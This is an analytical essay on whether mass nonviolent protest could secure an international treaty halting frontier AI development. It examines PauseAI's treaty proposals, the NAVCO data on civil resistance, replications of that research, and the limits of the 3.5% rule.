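# Could mass civil resistance bring about an international halt to frontier AI development?

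## What would an international halt require, and what counts as civil resistance?

Several campaign groups want governments to sign a treaty halting development of the most capable artificial intelligence. They mainly fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at almost everything, before anyone knows how to control it. Some of these campaigners expect a mass protest movement to win the treaty. The best-known evidence for that expectation comes from a different subject, the study of unarmed movements that brought down governments, so this section needs terms from both subjects.

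### Frontier AI and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and discussing a diagnosis, while a narrow one might only read X-rays. Developers train these systems by running vast amounts of data through them while an algorithm adjusts their parameters, the internal numbers that determine their behaviour. Training a frontier system takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few developers can afford.

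A handful of companies and laboratories do frontier AI development, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a data page from a research group that measures the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity used by five of the largest, all American-owned, in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. In December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide (DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million), but OpenAI's capacity clearly grew, rising about seventeenfold in two years.

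China comes second, far behind the United States in hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The gap in finished systems is much smaller. American developers produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers 30, according to a count reported by the United Nations University (UNU), and in March 2026 the best American model led by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). A halt would therefore have to bind two rival governments above all.

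### What campaigners ask for

An international halt is a binding agreement among the states that host frontier AI development to stop training more capable systems, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. It is also called a "pause" or "moratorium".

PauseAI, a federation of citizens' groups in more than fifteen countries, has the most fully worked-out version of the demand. The short form, in its *Theory of Change*, is "Globally halt frontier AI development until we know how to do it safely", with democratic control as a further condition. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, writing for the group in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describe the end state as "a global moratorium on training the most capable systems", together with "verification mechanisms" and "a standing body to enforce it". They treat the pause as a tool and write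 that they would back a better one if it turned up. The group's charter (PauseAI Global, 2026) rules out a permanent stop and would end the pause once binding international safety standards exist.

PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty creating an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would approve large training runs and the release of new models. States would allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if somebody could guarantee their safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Current frontier systems are already well beyond GPT-4's abilities, so read literally, the rule would block their successors and many less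 capable models too. To detect violations, PauseAI listed chip tracking, energy monitoring, inspections of data centres and chip factories, and rewards for whistleblowers.

Four months later the group had become less patient with diplomacy. PauseAI (2025) called US and Chinese involvement "crucial" and asked for a new treaty process that would not take the usual years and that no single country could veto. It also wanted buy-in from all countries. These requirements seem hard to reconcile, and the proposal offers no mechanism for doing so.

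Technical work on such an agreement exists outside the protest movement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose limiting the scale of training and verifying compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how they are used. Their design relies heavily on verification because the parties would not trust one another. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. They think the scheme would work technically if states adopted it today, but warn that progress in AI methods could weaken it and say that the political will for it does not yet exist. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a milder design, in which a network of national safety institutes would audit models and could order a pause if the risks looked unacceptable.

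Two other measures are often called a pause. One is a pause in a single country. In September 2026 British members of parliament from several parties introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom but leave developers in California and Hangzhou free to continue. PauseAI wants individual countries, especially the United States, to act immediately, but does not expect any country to pause for long while its competitors continue. Da Rui and Fournes also say a unilateral pause is not a long-term solution.

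The other is a limit that a company sets for itself. OpenAI's safety framework, which the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes, commits the company to "halt further development" of models with a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can rewrite that rule, whereas under a binding halt, a party that wanted to resume would have to break or leave a treaty that other states were policing.

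PauseAI also argues that the whole industry would stop if any one of three firms in its supply chain did. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that developers use in training, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. This argument is somewhat overstated, because developers would keep the chips they already own and China's Huawei makes its own, though Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A stoppage could still slow frontier development a great deal without a treaty, but it would last only as long as the firm, or the government pressuring it, kept it up.

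Most official proposals for controlling AI stop well short of a halt. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. A government can support both measures and still want more capable systems every year.

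### What counts as civil resistance

Civil resistance is organised, unarmed collective action outside the ordinary institutional channels of politics. The most durable definition comes from Gene Sharp, who founded the academic study of the subject in 1973. *Civil Resistance* (Bartkowski and Merriman 2016) summarises Sharp as saying that people engage in nonviolent action when they do what custom or law forbids, refuse to do what custom or law expects of them, or both. Sharp catalogued 198 methods and sorted them into protest and persuasion, noncooperation, and nonviolent intervention.

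Noncooperation, which matters most for what follows, means withholding work, purchases, obedience or services that an opponent depends on. Engineers do this when they refuse to work on a training run, as do customers who cancel their subscriptions together. Sitting down across the entrance to a data centre is intervention, while holding a rally outside is protest, during which the company can keep operating.

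PauseAI Germany's autumn campaign included lobbying, a petition and a rally, of which only the rally is a borderline case of civil resistance. According to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), the group had been in contact with more than 100 offices in the German parliament since January and had collected the signatures of 153 professors under an appeal for a treaty. These activities fall outside civil resistance because they use channels that the political system provides. On 1 November, the group also held a rally of about 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate. Erica Chenoweth, the political scientist whose data most of this debate relies on, counts demonstrations among the methods of civil resistance, along with strikes and boycotts, in *Civil Resistance* (2021). By Sharp's test, though, a lawful march in a democracy breaks no rule and withholds nothing, so it is at most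 the mildest form of civil resistance. A movement that only marches has left the stronger methods unused. Bartkowski and Merriman note that many resisters also lobby and vote.

The definition of civil resistance clearly excludes violence and threats of violence, but it is less clear about property damage. The Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, reproduces a definition by Chenoweth that excludes violence "against people", so whether wrecking a server rack counts as civil resistance is open to dispute. PauseAI avoids that dispute. Da Rui and Fournes say the group will not ally with anyone it expects to foster violence, and they describe its protests as signals of how large and serious its constituency is, not as rebellion.

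Most protest over AI so far has taken this lawful form and has been small by the standards of mass movements. On 21 November 2026, PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a London rally for a moratorium, and two weeks later the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK led hundreds more to Downing Street, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. The second march called for regulation and an end to the expansion of data centres, so people who attend AI protests do not necessarily support a treaty. In Paris, the French group Pause IA planned to march from the American embassy to the Chinese one on 14 November, as Boero (2026) reported before the event in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*.

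The Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* appeal in the United States came closest to noncooperation. It asked people to walk out on 20 October, and its partners included a nurses' union. In San Francisco the day took the form of a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters with demands for Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). A one-day walkout by people who mostly do not work for AI companies costs those companies very little.

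According to the Commons Library's summary of Chenoweth's work, civil resistance gets its power from mass participation, which disrupts economic and political life and makes it harder for those in power to hold out. Mass participation also shows that sympathy for the cause extends well beyond the people in the street, which wins over more of the public. Finally, it causes loyalty shifts, in which insiders such as officials, police officers or business leaders conclude that the campaign has reached critical mass and stop cooperating with the opponent or change sides. The theory assumes that the opponent needs those insiders, whose institutions the literature calls pillars of support. The mechanism is weaker where the opponent does not need the protesters or anybody close to them. Bartkowski and Merriman describe how the scholar April Carter made this point about foreign occupations, where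 the occupier may not depend on the people it occupies, who then have to reach the occupier's own public or outside powers. Protesters in Berlin who want to stop a laboratory in California are in a loosely similar position.

Most of the statistical evidence concerns maximalist campaigns, which aim to remove a government, expel an occupier or win territorial independence. A campaign for an AI treaty would instead leave every government in place and ask several of them to adopt the same policy. Chenoweth has warned that findings about maximalist campaigns may not apply to reform movements.

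### From protest to treaty

For mass protest to produce a halt, a sequence of things has to happen:

1. Very large numbers of people take part, for long enough and in places where it matters.
2. The government of a leading state, which in practice means the United States or China, changes its policy and backs a halt.
3. Rival states agree to the same terms.
4. The parties comply, and go on complying after the crowds have gone home.

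All of this has to happen before developers build the systems that the treaty exists to prevent.

Each step can fail even if the one before it succeeds. The second step currently looks distant in Washington. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency. The third step is hard even among governments that worry about the risks. At the same meeting, President Macron called for stronger oversight but also said that France intends to compete in the frontier race. On compliance, PauseAI itself points out that training gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve, so inspectors would have more and smaller projects to find each year.

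As an illustration, if each of the four steps had an even chance once the previous one had happened, the whole sequence would succeed one time in sixteen, without accounting for the deadline. A shock could change the odds of several steps at once, and da Rui and Fournes are counting on one. They expect that a triggering event, probably a frightening one, will open a short window in which a treaty becomes possible, and that only a movement already in place can use it.

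PauseAI does not claim that the movement would be enough. It writes, "We cannot deliver a pause unilaterally", and says a pause needs a visible public mandate, agreement among elites that pausing is right, political will in several major powers, a technical framework ready for use, and the capacity to act when an opportunity arises. PauseAI hopes to help with the mandate, the political will and the capacity to act, and leaves most of the rest to experts and policy organisations.

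One claim is that a mass movement could secure a halt alone. A single large, well-run movement that failed to win a comparable ban would count heavily against it. Another claim is that no halt will come without a movement, though other things may be needed too. Failed movements do not refute that claim, but a binding agreement that governments reached without public pressure would, because it would show that officials can reach one out of their own alarm or self-interest. A movement might also be neither sufficient nor necessary and still make a halt likelier or bring it sooner.

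Da Rui and Fournes offer some direct evidence that public pressure is what is missing. At their conference in Brussels in February, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with their position and asked for more public support. This evidence is limited, because she is only one sympathetic legislator and her parliament governs none of the leading developers' home countries.

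## How often have mass nonviolent campaigns succeeded?

In the best-known dataset on the subject, about half of the nonviolent mass campaigns since 1900 fully achieved their goals, roughly twice the rate for armed ones. For an AI treaty, the success rate itself matters more than the comparison with violence that campaigners like to quote, since the people demanding a treaty are not choosing between nonviolent and armed campaigns. Both figures depend on which campaigns the researchers counted and how they classified them.

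### Building the dataset

NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes) grew out of an argument at a workshop. In 2006 Erica Chenoweth was a new research fellow at Harvard who had studied terrorism and civil war and suspected that only force brought major political change, according to Nicholasen, in *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. Challenged to prove it, Chenoweth spent two years collecting cases with Maria Stephan of the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, an organisation that spreads knowledge of nonviolent methods. The results changed Chenoweth's mind. Chenoweth's initial doubts are some reassurance about the two researchers' motives, but not about the quality of their data.

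The original article, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), uses the campaign as its unit of analysis and defines it as "a series of repetitive, durable, organized, and observable events" directed at a target to achieve a goal. A single march does not qualify, however large. Nearly all the campaigns are maximalist.

The researchers label each campaign as primarily nonviolent or primarily violent, based on its main method of struggle. This is looser than the definition of a nonviolent campaign in their 2011 book, quoted in *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020), which rules out physical violence. A movement counts as violent only if it takes up arms and fights something like a war, with at least a thousand battle casualties, according to *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy*. The article's author studied NAVCO in graduate school and wrote it for Convergence, a magazine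 for left-wing organisers. The labels therefore separate armed movements from unarmed ones, and many unarmed movements also riot.

Success also has a narrow meaning. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) counts a campaign as successful only if it overthrows the government or wins independence within a year of its peak, and if researchers judge that the campaign had a discernible effect on that outcome. A dictator's death from old age during a protest wave would not count.

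The time limit excludes slow victories. The researchers classify the First Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, as a nonviolent campaign that was failing in its peak year of 1990, though it ended with the Oslo Accords three years later. The definition also ignores what happens after a victory. Ukrainians met it when they drove President Viktor Yanukovych from power in February 2014, but Russia then seized Crimea and fuelled a war in the east.

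### Twice as often as armed campaigns

The original data cover 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth later reported on a longer series of 628 campaigns through 2019, 325 of them nonviolent. Among the 565 that had ended, the nonviolent campaigns succeeded outright 51% of the time, had limited success 16% of the time and failed 33% of the time. The figures for violent campaigns were 26%, 12% and 61%. The gap in success rates was nearly the same as in the original data, although success rates for both kinds have fallen since 2010.

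Nonviolent campaigns also tend to reach their goals sooner than violent ones, according to a study led by Ilker Kalin and described in Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026).

Chenoweth and Stephan's main explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, and more kinds of people. In their account, nonviolence lowers four obstacles to joining: physical demands, moral scruples, lack of information and the commitment required. An elderly shopkeeper can close the shop for a day but will probably not join a guerrilla band. Mass participation causes disruption, makes a campaign more resilient and gives it more room to invent new tactics.

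Diverse movements are more likely to produce loyalty shifts because their members have ties to people inside the regime. Chenoweth gives three examples. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners came out in support of the anti-apartheid movement after international sanctions and Black-led strikes and boycotts. In Sudan in 2019, unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government.

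The 2008 article also argues that a government can easily justify attacking armed rebels, but that attacking unarmed people can backfire by leading its own supporters to stop obeying, more people to join the protests and foreign governments to impose sanctions. Soldiers also find it safer to defect to a movement that will not kill them, and officials are readier to bargain with opponents who have not been killing their colleagues.

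Movements might choose nonviolence mostly where the odds are already good, against weak or mild governments. Chenoweth replies that most regimes meet unarmed protesters with brute force, and that nonviolent campaigns still do far better after controlling for the type of regime, its repression and its military capacity. That reply relies on regression models in the 2011 book that have not held up well.

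### Rerunning the models

A regression estimates how strongly nonviolence is associated with success among campaigns that are otherwise comparable. Chenoweth and Stephan's book has eight such models, each adjusting for a different set of factors, such as the country's population, how democratic its government is and whether the regime used violent repression. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (2023), Christoph Dworschak, a political scientist at the University of York, reran all eight with their public data and code. The reruns reproduced the coefficients, which measure the strength of the association, almost exactly, but not the significance levels.

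| Model | Campaigns | Adjusts for campaign size? | Coefficient for nonviolence (standard error) | Significance level in the book | Significance level on replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | Yes | 0.91 (0.49) | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 153 | Yes | 0.52 (0.43) | 1% | None |
| 3 | 163 | Yes | 0.43 (0.43) | 1% | None |
| 4 | 323 | No | 1.09 (0.25) | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 323 | No | 1.26 (0.26) | 1% | 1% |
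| 6 | 323 | No | 1.08 (0.28) | 1% | 1% |
| 7 | 134 | Yes | 0.96 (0.53) | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 134 | Yes | 0.43 (0.68) | 1% | None |

The book gives the results of models 2, 3 and 8 three asterisks, its mark for significance at the 1% level. If nonviolence made no difference to success, a result significant at that level would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But in model 8, which adjusts for the most factors, the coefficient is smaller than its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, so the result cannot be statistically distinguished from zero.

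The asterisks came from a different test. A footnote in the book explained that nonviolence and the number of participants were "jointly significant", which means the two together help to predict success. The number of participants could account for all of that effect. Chenoweth and Stephan put the joint result next to the coefficient for nonviolence alone in exactly the three models where that coefficient had failed the ordinary test. In models 1 and 7 they reported the ordinary test. Anyone who missed the footnote would have taken model 8 for stronger evidence than model 7, when it was much weaker.

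Nonviolence is strongly associated with success in the table's three models that leave out campaign size, but the association is weak or undetectable in the five that adjust for it. The models cover different numbers of campaigns because data on participants are often missing, but Dworschak found the same differences in significance after running all eight on identical cases.

It is hard to know whether to adjust for campaign size. If nonviolence works by drawing bigger crowds, comparing only campaigns of equal size removes the effect researchers want to measure. But a movement may be able to stay peaceful because it already has mass support, and it might have won anyway. In that case, leaving size out attributes the effect of popularity to nonviolence. Dworschak thinks both are probably happening, so the estimates are biased whether or not they adjust for size.

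He therefore ran the analysis with and without campaign size. With size included, nonviolent campaigns were about 20 percentage points more likely to succeed in model 7 and 12 points more likely in model 8. Without it, the advantages grew to 34 and 26 points and were statistically significant. He then asked how strong a hidden factor would have to be to undo these larger estimates. A factor as influential as the campaign's type of goal (regime change, secession or ending an occupation) would be just about enough in model 7 and easily enough in model 8. A movement's popularity before it chose its methods might well be that influential, but nobody has a measure of it.

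Chenoweth and Stephan also used instrumental variables to answer the criticism that movements choose their methods according to their chances of success. This technique needs a factor that pushes movements towards nonviolence but affects their success in no other way. The factors they used included the state's material power and how democratic it was. Dworschak objects that both probably affect a campaign's chances directly, and the book's own main models allow for that possibility.

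The most recent replication, Crabtree and Holbein's *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026), is harsher. They conclude that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance, and that the book's findings do not survive modest and reasonable changes to the models. They found no evidence that nonviolence backfires, but they dispute the claim that it has a large advantage everywhere.

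Chenoweth and Stephan have corrected their book, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), but stand by its conclusion, so the dispute continues. The book's web page has an erratum and thirteen pages of corrected tables from April 2026, the same month Crabtree and Holbein finished their paper. In August, Chenoweth and Stephan released a working paper called "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong", which is listed among recent publications in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*.

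### Failures that nobody recorded

The other main criticism is that some campaigns are missing from the data. It matters more for a movement estimating its own chances, because a dataset that leaves out failures makes success look more common than it is.

Chenoweth and Stephan compiled their nonviolent cases mainly from three books, then checked them against encyclopedias, case studies and the advice of about a dozen experts. Dworschak went back to the three books, none of which was meant to list every nonviolent campaign. One is a study of transitions from autocracy to democracy, so its cases are mostly successes. Another discusses a few chosen campaigns, both successes and failures. The third is a bibliography of "major examples" that its compilers drew from English-language works in British libraries. Chenoweth and Stephan had more systematic sources for violent campaigns, including a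 standard dataset of wars.

Historians record campaigns that topple governments, whatever their methods. They often record failed armed rebellions too, because these kill people and attract foreign reporters. An unarmed movement that faded out in a provincial capital in 1926 may have left almost no trace. Dworschak calls this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there.

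Dworschak tested how much overlooked failures could matter by adding hypothetical ones to the data. He used model 7, the fullest model in which nonviolence still had a significant effect. The original analysis had dropped 28 real nonviolent failures because some information about them was missing. Dworschak filled the gaps with plausible values in 50 different ways, which gave him 1,400 possible failures. He drew one at random, added it to the 134 campaigns, reran the model, and repeated this 10,000 times. In most runs, the one added failure was enough to make the effect of nonviolence no longer significant, even at the 10% level.

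That is less damning than it sounds, because model 7 had only just passed the 10% threshold and a small change could make its result insignificant. Losing significance also doesn't show that nonviolence makes no difference. Dworschak separately resampled the original campaigns 10,000 times without adding any failures. The effect of nonviolence was positive in 93% of the resamples but passed the 10% test in only 28%. Nonviolent campaigns most likely did have some advantage, but 134 cases are too few to estimate it precisely. When size is left out of the model, it takes many more missing failures to remove the significant result, more than 17 in model 7 and more than seven in model 8.

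The raw two-to-one gap is even more robust. Of the 134 campaigns, 29 of the 50 nonviolent ones succeeded (58%), compared with 23 of the 84 violent ones (27%). The two rates would be level only if the sample were missing another 56 nonviolent failures, on top of the 21 it includes. In a similar test, Chenoweth and Stephan assumed that half of the violent campaigns were really failed nonviolent ones, and still did not find violence more successful. Dworschak accepts this as a first step but points out that the test adjusts for nothing else.

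The success rate by itself is more sensitive to missing failures. If the record to 2019 had missed one failed nonviolent campaign for every one it included, the true rate of outright success would be about 38%, not 51%.

In a 2015 article that Dworschak summarises, the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq named 13 South American campaigns that seemed to meet NAVCO's criteria but were not in the dataset. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. That is 27%, about the same as the dataset's rate for violent campaigns. Eleven cases from one continent cannot establish the worldwide rate, but the result is in the direction the streetlight argument predicts. Chenoweth replied in 2016 that the first version of NAVCO had missed some cases, and that Lehoucq might have applied different criteria for inclusion.

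Alexei Anisin took the complaint further in 2020, arguing that NAVCO omits failed nonviolent revolutions and also "a plethora of successful violent revolutions". If Anisin is right, the data overstate the success rate of nonviolent campaigns and understate that of violent ones. Anisin also objected to starting the data in 1900 and to classifying campaigns by their main method, and concluded that nonviolent campaigns succeed less than half the time. That disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Chenoweth's own figure for outright success is 51%.

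Chenoweth has answered such criticisms mainly with more data. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay 2022) introduced NAVCO 2.1, which corrects known errors and follows 389 campaigns year by year from 1945 to 2013. The version that runs to 2019 also made some use of news reports to find candidate campaigns. Dworschak welcomes this but says that most versions still start from campaigns experts already know about, so they can still miss quiet failures. He did not rerun his tests on the newer versions, which lack some of the variables the models need.

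### Riots inside nonviolent campaigns

Even with a complete list of campaigns, people would dispute which ones were nonviolent. The Convergence article argues that nearly all campaigns labelled nonviolent included riots, sabotage or fights with the police. In Serbia in 2000, a standard example of nonviolent success, protesters broke through police lines with a bulldozer, sacked the state television headquarters and set fire to the parliament. Crowds in Tunisia and Egypt burned police stations in 2011. By NAVCO's standards, all of these campaigns were primarily nonviolent, and so were the riots that forced out Nepal's prime minister in 2025.

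If the research counts movements with some rioting as nonviolent, its headline result compares unarmed movements with wars and cannot show that strictly peaceful movements do better than those with some rioting. Convergence complains that people misuse the research by citing it against protesters who break windows.

The objection is sound for the headline figures. Chenoweth and Shay have partly answered it by recording how widespread and how severe the violence on a campaign's fringes was in each year. They found that such violence has become more common in recent nonviolent campaigns. Researchers can therefore compare disciplined campaigns with more violent ones, which the two labels alone did not allow. Chenoweth also expects violence to hurt campaigns, because governments infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence before they have won broad support, which would be odd if violence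 helped. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on what governments believe, and they could be wrong.

NAVCO's totals give PauseAI little guidance on how strict its ban on violence should be, because a lawful rally and one that ended in broken windows would fall into the same category.

### Size and success

The link between size and success has held up better under criticism than the advantage of nonviolence over violence. In Dworschak's rerun of models 7 and 8, the coefficient for the number of participants is about three times its standard error and significant at the 1% level in both models. Convergence, although hostile to much of this research, agrees that the success of nonviolent campaigns in the data depends on their size.

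The coefficient on the country's population is about the same size, with the opposite sign. Together, the two coefficients suggest that the important quantity is the share of the population that takes part, so a crowd of 100,000 matters more in Serbia than in India. The 3.5% rule is a much stronger version of the same idea.

Unrecorded failures probably do not weaken this finding. A campaign that left no record was most likely small, so adding the missing cases would tend to strengthen the link between small size and failure.

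Cause and effect are hard to separate. People join a movement when it looks likely to win, so a regime that is already collapsing will draw large protests. The participation figures are also rough, especially for the early twentieth century, and they poorly capture people who take part without appearing in public, such as workers who stay home.

In the models, campaigns whose opponents used violence against them were much less likely to succeed, even after adjusting for size. Repression may well backfire in particular cases, but across violent and nonviolent campaigns together, backfire has not been enough to cancel the damage that repression does.

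In the interview with Nicholasen, Chenoweth agreed with the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci that large numbers of participants are necessary but not sufficient, and said that an effective campaign can take years of preparation before people are ready to mobilise. On PolicyCast, a Harvard podcast, Chenoweth said there was no evidence that nonviolent protests succeed on their own. The nonviolent campaigns, about half of which succeeded, also used strikes, boycotts and other forms of noncooperation, which the movement against frontier AI has hardly begun to try.

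## Does mobilising 3.5% of a population guarantee success?

No. At least one peaceful campaign, in Bahrain, passed 3.5% and still failed. Very large campaigns have won much more often than smaller ones, but there have been too few of them to estimate their failure rate precisely. Activists usually hear the stronger claim that 3.5% guarantees success. That claim appeals to a movement that wants an AI treaty, because it would reduce a hard political problem to recruiting a known number of people.

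### From 5% to 3.5%

The idea started as a conjecture about 5%, which the political scientist Mark Lichbach (1995) published in an article, *The 5% Rule*, and a book, *The Rebel's Dilemma*. The book tries to explain why anyone rebels. As Latzko explains in a review, everyone benefits if a movement wins, whether or not they took part, so a rational person would stay at home and let others take the risks. Lichbach identified nearly two dozen ways round this free-rider problem, such as making it easier to join or building on existing communities, but none of them removes it completely. He therefore expected that no opposition could get more than about 5% of a population to act, but that 5% would be enough to bring a government down.

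Chenoweth had the data to check the second half of the conjecture, and put the threshold below 5% in a TEDx talk in Boulder, Colorado (text in Chenoweth, 2013, *Conferencia de Erica Chenoweth el 21 de septiembre de 2013*). Chenoweth reported that no campaign had failed after achieving "the active and sustained participation of just 3.5% of the population", and that many had succeeded with far less. Every campaign above 3.5% was nonviolent.

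The first of those claims became famous. Robson (2019) wrote in *The '3.5% rule'*, an article for BBC Future, that campaigns at that level "have never failed to bring about change". Climate activists in Extinction Rebellion adopted the number, and Convergence gives a first-hand account of training sessions where somebody proposed calculating how many people a campaign needed by taking 3.5% of the target population.

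In April 2020 Chenoweth responded with *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, which reported a clear failure above the 3.5% threshold and called the rule "a tendency, rather than a law".

### What the number counts

The 3.5% refers to peak participation, which is the number of people observed at a campaign's largest single event divided by the country's population. That event is usually a demonstration when the campaign is nonviolent. For armed campaigns, the researchers used the largest number of fighters, according to the Commons Library.

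The 2013 talk misled people by describing the 3.5% figure as "sustained" participation. In *The rule of 3.5% has been broken*, Tanner (2021) admitted that the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere had always described it that way because the talk did. The figure is actually based on the highest number of observed participants directly confronting the opponent, according to a footnote to the talk's published text.

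The 2020 Black Lives Matter protests show how much the choice of measure matters. Tanner cites estimates that 15 to 26 million Americans took part that summer, or roughly 4.5% to 8% of the population, and polls in which support peaked at 67%. Neither figure can be compared with the 3.5% threshold, because the first adds up participation over many separate days and the second includes people who supported the protests without taking part.

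Wider public support matters to why the 3.5% rule might work. Chenoweth compares the crowd to the tip of an iceberg, because when 3.5% of a country is in the street, a much larger share probably sympathises. Nobody polled Albanians in 1991 or Sudanese villagers in 2019 in a way that lets researchers compare campaigns, so they have to use crowd size as a proxy for support. A movement that reaches 3.5% without that wider sympathy may lack what made the threshold useful.

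### How many campaigns crossed the line

Very few campaigns have mobilised 3.5% of a population. Convergence points out that the First Intifada, at 3.45%, ranked eleventh in the original data, so at most ten of the 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 can have passed 3.5%. According to the 2013 talk, all of those succeeded. They include Czechoslovakia's Velvet Revolution of 1989, Estonia's Singing Revolution, the fall of communism in Albania, Georgia's Rose Revolution of 2003 and Lebanon's Cedar Revolution of 2005. Egypt's protests of 2013 and the Sudanese uprising of 2019 joined the list later.

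Tanner reports from the 2020 paper that two campaigns in the updated data passed the 3.5% threshold and failed. About 6% of Bahrain's population mobilised in the uprising that began in 2011, and about 4% of Brunei's did in 1962. Both mobilisations were short-lived and targeted a monarch in a tiny country who had powerful foreign backers. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* quotes Chenoweth as saying that Saudi Arabia provided troops in Bahrain.

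Brunei is a weaker counterexample to the 3.5% rule than Bahrain because its 1962 revolt, which British troops put down, was an armed uprising. The 2020 paper's summary names only Bahrain as a nonviolent movement that failed above 3.5%. Brunei does contradict the claim in the 2013 talk that every campaign above 3.5% was nonviolent.

Even a perfect record of ten successes does not rule out a substantial failure rate. If campaigns above 3.5% fail at a true rate *f*, and one campaign's outcome does not affect another's, the chance that ten in a row succeed is (1 − *f*)^10. That chance is about 35% if *f* is 10%, and 11% if *f* is 20%. It drops below 2.5%, the usual cutoff for a 95% confidence interval, only when *f* reaches about 31%, so ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from zero to about 31%.

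When the record includes failures, the same method needs both an upper and a lower limit on the failure rate. The upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing that many or more is 2.5%. With two failures in twelve, if *f* were 48%, the chance of two or fewer would be 0.52^12 + 12(0.48)(0.52^11) + 66(0.48^2)(0.52^10), or about 2.7%, so the upper limit is just above 48%.

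| Record above 3.5% | Observed failure rate | True failure rates it allows (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 campaigns, no failures | 0% | 0–31% |
| 11 campaigns, 1 failure (adding Bahrain) | 9% | 0.2–41% |
| 12 campaigns, 2 failures (adding Brunei too) | 17% | 2–48% |
| 20 campaigns, 2 failures (hypothetical) | 10% | 1–32% |

The last row allows for newer successes in the updated data, which mean that twelve campaigns is probably a little low. Even with twenty, the record would be consistent with an underlying failure rate of three in ten.

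These intervals are also too narrow, because the campaigns were not independent. Of the seven successes named above, the Czechoslovak, Estonian and Albanian ones all came as the Soviet bloc was collapsing, so to some extent they are a single piece of evidence counted three times.

The record is strong evidence that campaign size is related to success. Nonviolent campaigns in the original data succeeded 53% of the time. If that were also the true rate above 3.5%, ten successes out of ten would happen about once in 570 tries. *XR* (Carlyle, 2019), an article on Extinction Rebellion's use of the rule, reports that the original data had more than 100 nonviolent campaigns. If there were exactly 100, removing the ten largest would leave about 43 successes among 90, or 48%. Campaigns above 3.5% have therefore done much better than smaller ones, which succeeded about half the time.

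By the same arithmetic, at least four in five successful campaigns never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth's own paper states that most successful mass nonviolent movements stayed below that threshold. Most campaigns that did reach it succeeded, but an article from Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth works, wrongly describes the rule as the observation that most successful movements mobilised at least that share.

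### Why 3.5 and not some other number

The cutoff is 3.5% because of one failed campaign, the First Intifada. Chenoweth and Stephan estimated that 150,000 Palestinians took part in it in 1990. Convergence observes that, taken literally, the rule implies that 152,000 participants would have ended the Israeli occupation.

Chenoweth does not claim that mobilising 3.5% of a population guarantees success. The figure also has a weakness in how it was derived. Every set of campaigns has a largest failure, so anyone can draw a line just above it and truthfully report that no campaign beyond the line has failed. In the original data, that line was at about 3.5%. Now that Bahrain's failed campaign is in the data, the same procedure would give a "6% rule", and a larger failure would raise it again. Because the threshold was set where the failures stopped, the perfect record above it was partly guaranteed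 in advance, so the once-in-570 calculation is less impressive than it looks.

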